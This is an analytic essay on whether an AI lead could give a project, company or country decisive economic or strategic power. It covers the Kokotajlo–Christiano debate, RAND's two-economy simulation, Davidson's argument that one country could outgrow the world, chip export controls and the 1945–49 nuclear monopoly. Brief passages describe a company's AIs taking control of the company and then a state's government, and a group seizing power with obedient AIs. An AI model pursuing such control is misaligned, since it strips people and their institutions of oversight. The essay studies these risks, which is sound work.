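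The size of the project matters too. Christiano pointed out that a project with more computing power than all others combined would account for a large fraction of the world's spending and look more like a coalition of states than a company. A commenter made a similar point about the 30-year figure, which Kokotajlo had taken from the largest countries. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double in size nearly seventeen times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to who can take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later.

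Christiano was much more willing to believe that a state could do it. He agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. A state can also avoid the money problem. Kokotajlo imagined a government taxing an AI-driven economy and spending the proceeds on a secret project, whose budget would grow with the economy.

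In the review, Kokotajlo wondered whether the two of them had been talking past each other. He had pictured a company gaining control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps "some skullduggery", not by fighting a war against the United States. Usually, the company's own AIs would have gained control of the company first. Such a company would need to be well ahead of other people in political skill, but it wouldn't need to be thirty industrial-era years ahead of every other developer, because it would take over a state's power instead of building its own.

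Kokotajlo later asked Christiano, in Christiano's 2021 question-and-answer session *AMA*, how likely it was that various developments would bring the world to a point of no return before AI noticeably sped up economic growth. One was that the leading projects would hoard their technology and still stay ahead. Christiano gave this perhaps 5%, because a country that hoarded would need a very large lead to outcompete one that used the same technology to grow. He gave about 25% to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy begins to double within a single year before it has completed a doubling over four years. He said all his figures were unreliable and made up on the spot. With the 5%, he wasn't directly responding to Kokotajlo's 30%, which covered any decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff, including one gained after growth had sped up.

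Someone replied to Christiano that the lead might not have to be so large. Extra money would buy little progress if the best researchers were committed to their own project and chipmakers had no chips left to sell. Using a technology openly might also show competitors how it works. A leader should then hoard its discoveries unless the income from releasing one would pay for more than one new discovery, after allowing for what rivals learn from the release.

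## RAND's 2026 simulation of two competing economies

Kokotajlo's corrected argument depends on how many ideas a leader can keep secret. A leader might also pull ahead because it uses AI more widely than its rival, or because it spends its extra income on more chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), combines these effects in a mathematical model of a leading and a following economy to work out when an early lead shrinks and when it compounds.

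Sytsma calls the second case a decisive economic advantage, in which the gap keeps widening by itself and the follower can't realistically restore the balance. It differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because a much richer economy can't necessarily coerce a poorer one. But it would be a large step towards that kind of advantage, and Sytsma cites Tom Davidson's argument that faster growth alone could be enough for dominance.

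### The gaps and what moves them

The model's technology gap (x) compares the two economies' productivity per unit of labour, human or artificial. The deployment gap (z) compares how much of each economy's work AI does, and the hardware gap (h) compares the chips, data centres and energy available to run it. A fourth gap covers all other capital, such as buildings and machinery. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 about a hundred times as much.

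Three equations give the yearly change in the first three gaps:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the gap in income per person. The table explains the coefficients and gives the range that Sytsma allowed for each.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | How fast a temporary head start widens each gap | 0 to 1 |
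| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI helps the leader pull further ahead | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves through experience with deployed AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much extra deployment better technology makes possible | 0 to 1 |
| λz | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
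| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much an income advantage adds to the leader's hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |

If nothing else affected the technology gap, a λx of −0.14 would halve it in about five years, and +0.14 would double it in the same time. The term min(z, h) means the leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. The shortage term, τ·max(z − h, 0), is zero until the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

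The income gap depends 30% on the capital gap and 70% on the productivity gap, which is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps (x + z). Sytsma runs the model with two kinds of capital market. With fast capital, investment immediately rises to match productivity, so the income gap equals the productivity gap. With slow capital, only 70% of a new productivity gap shows up in income at first, and the rest follows over years as the leader builds up its capital.

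### When a gap feeds on itself

The head starts are temporary, so the other coefficients determine whether the gaps eventually shrink or grow. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps shrink only if λx + λz is negative and λx·λz is greater than β·ρ. Because λz is always negative, a positive λx makes λx·λz negative, so the second condition fails and the gaps grow. Sytsma treats this as the model's version of an intelligence explosion.

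The gaps can also grow when λx is negative, if β·ρ exceeds λx·λz. The leader learns from deploying its AI and deploys the improved AI more widely, and this "flywheel" widens its lead faster than the follower can close it. Values from the middle of the ranges easily meet this condition, with β·ρ at 0.25 and λx·λz at only about 0.03.

But a leader that deploys so quickly soon runs short of hardware and can then learn faster only by buying more. The condition for a growing gap becomes β·μ > λx·(λh + μ). With mid-range values and a negative λx, the left side is about 0.026 and the right side about 0.028. Because the two sides are nearly equal, the gap changes very slowly in either direction. A leader that reinvests more of its income can still make the gap grow, and its hardware then becomes what Sytsma calls a moat.

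Slow capital delays the growth of the income gap, but it can't stop a technology gap that is already feeding on itself.

### What the runs show

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each length had 500 runs with fast capital and 500 with slow. Sytsma drew every other varying coefficient independently and uniformly from its range. A run counts as extreme if the leader's income per person reaches 100 times the follower's. If the two start at parity, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio.

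In the simulation, a head start is the period in which the leader gains ground for reasons outside the model, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation. A twelve-month head start therefore doesn't mean that the follower is a year behind.

| Head start | Gaps shrink, fast capital | Gaps shrink, slow capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
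| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gaps shrink in about 20% of runs whatever the size of the head start, because none of the conditions for a gap to grow depends on the head start. The small differences in those two columns are about what chance would produce.

A longer head start brings extreme dominance sooner, so more runs reach it within 20 years. The time saved depends on the feedback. If λx acted alone, doubling the initial gap would save 0.69/λx years, or about 1.4 years when λx is 0.5 and about 7 years when it is 0.1.

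In the remaining 28% or so of runs, the gap grows but never reaches a hundredfold. After 20 years, the leader in these runs is on average only about 30% richer than the follower. The model therefore does not imply an 80% chance of dominance.

Of the 2,024 extreme runs, 1,942 (96%) have a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drives 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel alone drives two. According to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with a positive λx and 14.5 years without one, though a few runs with a positive λx take only three years.

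### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested two responses, both starting when the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. The stronger one, "full-stack denial", represents controls on advanced chips and restrictions on supply chains. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and subtracts 0.04 from λx and 0.02 from λh. This prevents 67.5% of extreme outcomes when λx is negative but only 6.2% when it is positive. The milder response, which limits the leader's access to markets in other countries, prevents 14.5% and 0.6% of extreme outcomes in those two cases, respectively.

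The 6.2% may reflect the policy Sytsma chose more than the nature of intelligence explosions. Subtracting 0.04 makes a positive λx negative only if it was below 0.04, which is true of 8% of the positive values in the range. The strong version of denial subtracts 0.06, which would be enough for 12% of them, and prevents 11.5% of extreme outcomes. A follower that copied the leader's models, by stealing them or training on their outputs, might reduce λx much more.

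Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When λx is positive, strong denial prevents about a quarter of extreme outcomes if the follower starts early, and that share falls quickly as the follower waits. But force matters a lot when λx is negative. At the fivefold trigger, weak denial then prevents 30.1% of extreme outcomes and strong denial prevents 92.8%, though these two percentages come from only about 80 runs.

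### How much of the variance the feedback explains

Sytsma doesn't report shares of variance. The estimates below are this reference's own calculation from the published results.

If λx is drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, it is positive in 62.5% of runs, or about 2,500 of the 4,000. Of these, 1,942 (about 78%) are extreme, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. By the earlier formula for a two-valued factor, the sign of λx accounts for 0.625 × 0.375 × 0.72², or about 0.12, of the variance. That is roughly half of the total variance, which is 0.25 because about half of all runs are extreme.

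The length of the head start accounts for much less of the variance. Averaged over fast and slow capital, the extreme share rises from 42.3% with a three-month head start to 60.2% with 24 months, or about 1.6% of the variance. The speed of capital accounts for about 0.5%. Most of the rest must come from the exact values of the coefficients, including the size of λx as well as its sign.

The lead may still be important. Sytsma sampled the size of the initial advantage separately from its length, and a head start that adds 0.8 a year for three months produces the same gap as one that adds 0.1 a year for two years. The published tables don't show how the results vary with the size of the advantage, so we don't know how much of the variance size explains.

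The results also depend on how likely a positive λx is. Sytsma chose the range to explore possibilities, not to claim that the feedback is probably positive. If a forecaster gave a positive λx a 20% chance and changed nothing else, extreme dominance would occur in about 20% of cases instead of 51%. The sign of λx would still account for about half the variance.

### Why the feedback isn't takeoff speed

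It is tempting to read λx as takeoff speed and conclude that speed explains half the outcome. But λx describes how the gap between two economies changes, and a fast takeoff can leave that gap alone. Sytsma's derivation of the upper end of the range makes this clear:

λx ≈ persistence × relevance × (speed-up − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the current yearly logarithmic growth of AI software, equivalent to doubling every six months. The speed-up is how many times faster software improves once AI does the research. Sytsma takes 4 from work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who consider 3 to 6 plausible. Relevance is the share of software progress that matters for the economy's technology as a whole, and Sytsma sets it at one half. Persistence is the share of the speed-up that stays with the leader after leaks, imitation and other spillovers, and Sytsma sets it at one quarter. The result is 0.53, which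 Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

Because the terms multiply, speed would have no effect on λx without any secrecy, since everything would leak at once and persistence would be zero. If persistence fell from a quarter to an eighth, the speed-up would have to rise from 4 to 7 to keep λx the same, because speed-up minus one would have to double from 3 to 6. Doubling research speed would give a λx of 0.7 if the leader kept all of the benefit. Half the variance therefore comes from speed, secrecy and relevance combined, and the simulation can't separate their contributions.

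Relevance could well be lower than one half. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. Greater intelligence helps the agent choose what to test but doesn't shorten the tests. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as they might be in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. If new medicines and materials require slow physical tests, much of the software speed-up will take years to reach the economy.

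Another weakness of the formula is that a positive λx makes the technology gap widen faster the bigger it gets, which requires the leader's speed advantage to keep increasing. If the leader's research becomes four times faster and stays that way, the gap widens by the same amount every year. A long head start, in φ, would model this constant speed-up better, and dominance would then take longer.

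### The other ranges and what the model leaves out

Evidence for the other coefficients varies in quality. Sytsma bases the follower's catch-up in deployment on how smartphones spread, and its catch-up in hardware on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. The low end of λx comes from estimates of how quickly research loses its value, typically about 15% a year. The top of the range for μ corresponds to spending 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure, about the level a wartime mobilisation might reach. β and ρ have no precedent, so Sytsma lets both vary from no effect to a dominant one.

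Drawing the coefficients independently also rules out connections between them that probably exist. For example, a leader whose AI greatly accelerates its research has more reason to guard its secrets and more income to spend on chips. The model also doesn't have the follower try harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, fewer gaps would be self-reinforcing, and those that were would level off at some large size instead of growing forever.

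The more serious omissions are political. The model has only two economies, with no third countries, no alliances, and no institutions that might restrain the leader. It assumes that developers keep control of their AI, so an AI can never become the pole. It also models income but not how income is converted into power. The variance calculation therefore compares λx only with other economic factors. It can't show whether speed matters more than nationalisation, sabotage or a treaty, since none of these can happen in the model.

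### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The speed-up is the easiest term in the formula to check against events. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Anthropic proposed a way to track this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The company estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. The figure was for August, up from below 1% in February (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*).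 Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models rate how automated each kind of task was, so the estimate depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own role.

If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads and people did everything else at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be higher, because Claude also contributes to most of the other work. In July, Thomas Kwa of the evaluation organisation METR argued in its *Notes* (2026) that coding agents alone probably make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa inferred this from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before.

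METR assessed Anthropic's research again in November. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from that assessment that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, and that a shortage of computing power did not prevent this. If only the leader has this twofold speed-up, Sytsma's formula gives a λx of about 0.18, a third of the upper bound.

Davidson considers this strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require each improvement in AI to speed up research enough that the next improvement comes sooner, even with a fixed supply of chips. A shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent that. The same uncertainty applies to whether the speed-up is constant or λx is positive.

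Another sign of acceleration is that pretraining loss has been falling faster. This loss measures how badly a model that has finished the first stage of its training predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the results of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

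Putting 7 into Sytsma's formula as the speed-up would be wrong, because the figure shows only how quickly one measure improved, and AI may not be the main reason. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, part of the acceleration came from OpenAI making up for that delay.

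Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indexes show no break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from longer answers.

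### Faster progress for everyone

Shared acceleration is neutral here, as in Kokotajlo's corrected argument, because x doesn't change if both economies' technology improves at the same percentage rate. Sytsma's upper bound assumes that only the leader has automated its research.

If the leader doubles its research speed six months before the follower does, it gains one extra doubling of software quality at the current pace of software progress. This doubles the ratio of the leader's software quality to the follower's. The ratio stops growing once the follower's research speeds up too. It keeps growing only if research continues to accelerate as AI improves, or if the leader prevents the follower from getting the same speed-up.

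Recent competition between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how a general acceleration can reverse a lead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) breaks down the trend on Epoch AI's capability index by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which put it in front. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, from a slightly faster starting pace than OpenAI's, and Anthropic took the lead.

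nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from the same advance in reinforcement learning, which Anthropic simply adopted later. If so, the later acceleration is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research than it first appears. It is also an example of low persistence, since OpenAI's advantage from the new method lasted little more than a year.

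## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

RAND's model ends with a widening income gap and doesn't cover how wealth would become power. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought addressed that question in August 2025, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argues that a country leading in AI might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output, and could then gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that rivals would use force to stop it.

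### Why accelerating growth widens gaps

Recently, countries' output has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. American output is about eight times British output, and after a century of equal growth it would still be about eight times as large.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, which would buy still more labour. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. To illustrate the effect, he uses the equation

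Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is the time in years, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. An economy on this path grows at a yearly rate of k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that k is 0.01 and that two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
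|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 50 the larger economy's output becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe growth before physical limits slow it down.

The smaller economy stays 50 years behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars, but as growth accelerates, the same lag means a larger gap in output. In Davidson's own example, the leader starts with 50% more output than the follower, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower and over 99% of their combined output.

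By the same arithmetic, a leader only six months ahead would need its output to double about every 26 days. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may be possible at the limits of technology.

### Trade and the need for half of world output

So far we have assumed that each economy relies only on itself. But countries that trade also benefit from one another's output, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow without trading, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that the leader, or the bloc it belongs to, must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

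He thinks AI could let the United States outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States just over 70% of world output. The same relative growth would take China from about 20% to two thirds. Britain's rise is weak evidence for this, because it took four centuries, started from a tiny share and ended far short of half.

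A bloc might not need such a rise, since Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5%.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, relies on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML and would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace them. Davidson is not persuaded that this dependence would stop one country from outgrowing the rest of the world. He imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate a deal that lets it pull ahead.

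His reply holds only if everyone loses the same proportion of their output. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output loses two thirds of it, while the others lose one third of theirs. The leader's share drops to about 43%, and the rest of the world is on course to outgrow it. A country whose lead depends on imported machines could easily be in that position.

### Diffusion

Davidson takes diffusion much more seriously. Countries behind the frontier can copy technology that the leader has to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. Copying may require very little information. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it included a graph of how performance improved with more computation, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build.

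Selling AI abroad could spread technology even faster than copying does. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by putting their systems to work there. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build advanced robots in German factories. The robots and the factories that make the next generation are then in Germany. If several American companies compete for this business, German firms may also keep most of the profit.

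For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many of these sales, even though each one makes the country richer. A company considers its own revenue from a sale but not how much the sale helps foreign competitors. A perfectly coordinated country could charge foreigners for that help, but separate companies competing for customers probably wouldn't.

A small extension of the worked example shows why faster growth doesn't remove the need for coordination. Suppose each economy's growth rate is k times the sum of its own output and a fraction s of the other's, where s represents diffusion. The difference between the two growth rates is then k × (1 − s) times the difference in output. The larger economy starts with twice the output of the smaller one, and the table gives the ratio between them after the larger one has grown a thousandfold.

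| Diffusion (s) | Final ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 |
| 0.5 | about 24 |
| 0.9 | about 2.6 |

None of these ratios depends on k. Faster growth gets the larger economy to its thousandfold increase sooner, but by then the smaller one has gained as much from diffusion as it would have under slower growth. Only a lower s makes the final gap larger, and lowering s requires a government that can restrain its own companies. Faster growth would help the leader if copying failed to keep up, because s would then fall as growth accelerated.

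Davidson suggests two ways a country might try to outgrow the rest of the world. A small group could seize power, use obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy, and forbid any trade that helped foreigners catch up. Alternatively, the United States and its allies could act together against authoritarian states. He thinks many Americans would object to excluding other democracies, since it would make everyone poorer, including Americans.

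### The precedent for later splits

Davidson also considers an economic version of Bostrom's worry about groups that seize power. A majority bloc that outgrows everyone else might later split in the same way, so its members may prefer not to try to outgrow the others at all. Davidson replies that they might take the risk anyway, share an ideology that holds them together, or use AI to make binding promises. If the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent a split. He finds the replies about ideology and government especially convincing.

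The objection is strongest against an alliance, and the reply about government doesn't answer it in that case. The American-led bloc produces 50.5% of world output, so it would lose its majority if Australia alone left.

Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country will make that effort, or whether it would work.

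### Chip export controls in late 2026

Davidson thinks the most likely version of such an effort is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips. The US government introduced these controls, the existing policy closest to blocking diffusion, in October 2022 and has repeatedly changed course on them since. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the new regulations by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

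The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the controls in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China case by case. The change followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Davidson expects this kind of commercial pressure to work against a national strategy. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China.

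The rule that took effect on November 19 tightened the controls again. Before then, Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. They also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary considers chips sent to these five countries unusually likely to end up elsewhere.

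Congress may go further. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). That bill had not become law by December 4.

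Even the stricter controls fall well short of Davidson's condition, because they limit how much hardware China can use but don't stop an American company from using its AI to improve factories abroad. American policy encourages that kind of trade. In announcing the November rule, BIS (2026) said it was committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* describes a plan to establish global dominance through technology exports. Such exports might help an American-led bloc outgrow China, but they would make it harder for the United States to outgrow its own allies.

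### Whether a lead of months could be enough

In a reply to the essay, Kokotajlo thought that Davidson had set the requirements too high. He argued that after a fast takeoff, a country with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world, whether it was China or perhaps even Israel, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Kokotajlo's main reason was his earlier point that people copy technology at a human pace. He added that spying would dwindle once AIs did the research, because hardly any humans would know the secrets. Davidson answered that most technology spreads through sales and publications rather than spying, and that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. Davidson assumed that other countries would have capable AI too, while Kokotajlo assumed that their AI would be months out of date and that the leader's new products would be obsolete before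 anyone could copy them.

Davidson partly conceded the point. He estimated that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be worth as much as having a thousand times more researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times faster. Germany might then be unable to copy American technology in time, even with help from Chinese AI.

But he expects the software explosion to end eventually, after which the followers' AI would become about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories still took years to multiply, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo accepted this reasoning but expected industrial growth to begin during the software explosion. He thought that by the time a rival had made up the six months, the leader would already have more than half of the production that mattered for further growth.

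Davidson agreed that this would be enough, so they disagree largely about how quickly physical capital can double. If the rest of the world stood still, a country with 25% of the world's capital would need about 1.6 doublings to overtake everyone else combined. To do that in six months, it would have to double its capital every 3.8 months, while a country with 0.5% would have to do so about every 24 days. A fast software takeoff therefore isn't enough by itself, and a small country needs much faster industrial growth than a large one.

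Computing power matters too. Kokotajlo first imagined Israel with 5% of the world's computing power and the United States with more than ten times as much, but replaced the example because the United States would catch up too quickly. In the new example, the United States simply needs another six months.

Foreign suppliers could also refuse a bad offer from the leader. Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait six months and deal with the leader's rival instead. Kokotajlo thought that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that rebuilding ASML's capacity from its suppliers would take many months, which the leader might not have. He thought Kokotajlo's case was strongest if the leader could sabotage rival projects and so keep its monopoly for years.

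### A single company, and resources in space

A company could coordinate more easily than a country because it can refuse any sale that helps its competitors, but it would start with a small share of the world's productive capital, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. In *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in that time.

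He originally expected that, just after AI could replace human workers, capital would take about a year to double. He later decided that the relevant moment was the end of the software explosion, when AI would be much better, and became less sceptical. He still considers success unlikely, partly because the government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

Space offers another way to get ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of the solar system's resources, expanding into space wouldn't increase its share, but it could still make a temporary lead permanent. A country that had reached 90% of world output would eventually run out of technology to discover, and the others would catch up. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, the others would still have far fewer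 resources after catching up in technology.

### Whether output gives power over nuclear states

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued that a country that outgrew the rest of the world still couldn't dominate it while nuclear deterrence held. He noted that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Each can threaten to inflict terrible damage if its survival is at stake, and a richer America would face the same threat.

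Davidson agreed that the essay should have dealt with this. He replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which would probably let the country eventually destroy its rivals' ability to retaliate. If so, power conversion has another stage, because after outgrowing everyone the leader must still build the necessary defences or weapons, and its rivals keep their deterrent until it finishes.

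## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, dropped two on Japan that August, and faced no nuclear deterrent until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Yet this four-year monopoly didn't make it the world's single power. Espionage, restraint and a proposed treaty all played a part in the outcome. Officials and experts regularly look to this episode for lessons about superintelligence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

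### A small arsenal

The Department of Energy (1993) published official figures for the early stockpile more than forty years after the monopoly ended. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher counts.

| Year | Weapons (official) | Total yield in megatons (official) | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
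| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Both series probably overstate what was ready for use. In early 1947 the United States seems to have had parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. Delivery was also slow, since the first delivery system was a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013). Very few Americans knew any of this. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law on atomic energy, complained in a 1949 speech that hardly anyone could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

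Each of the 13 bombs the United States had in 1947 was about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki. They would have killed a huge number of people, but the Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million in the war with Germany and had kept fighting. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway describes a later attempt by researchers at Sarov, the Russian counterpart of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to work out when the American arsenal became decisive. They concluded from official American figures that about 1,000 fission bombs in 1953 still wouldn't have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957 the United States had thermonuclear weapons and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

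On that estimate, power conversion took between eight and twelve years, while the lead was four years and one month. The estimate is rough and covers only winning a war. Threats might have succeeded with fewer bombs, though controlling the Soviet Union afterwards would have taken much more than bombs. Still, the lead was only about half the shortest estimate, so the United States probably never came close to meeting the condition for dominance during its monopoly.

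### What the spies contributed

Soviet intelligence learned that a bomb was feasible in October 1941, from a British government report passed on by John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, later passed on far more. Holloway singles out his information on spontaneous fission in plutonium, in which some atoms split on their own and can set off the bomb too early. Soviet scientists couldn't have discovered this problem at the time because they had no plutonium to test. Fuchs also supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union copied that design for its first test.

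Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet project lie between six months and two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives that range for Klaus Fuchs alone. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, put the contribution of all the spies at one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Other sources describe the espionage as more fundamental. A CIA review of a biography of Fuchs calls the 1949 Soviet test the direct result of infiltrating the Manhattan Project. The physicist Frank Close judges that Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet project, according to *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon*, The Spectator's review of his book.

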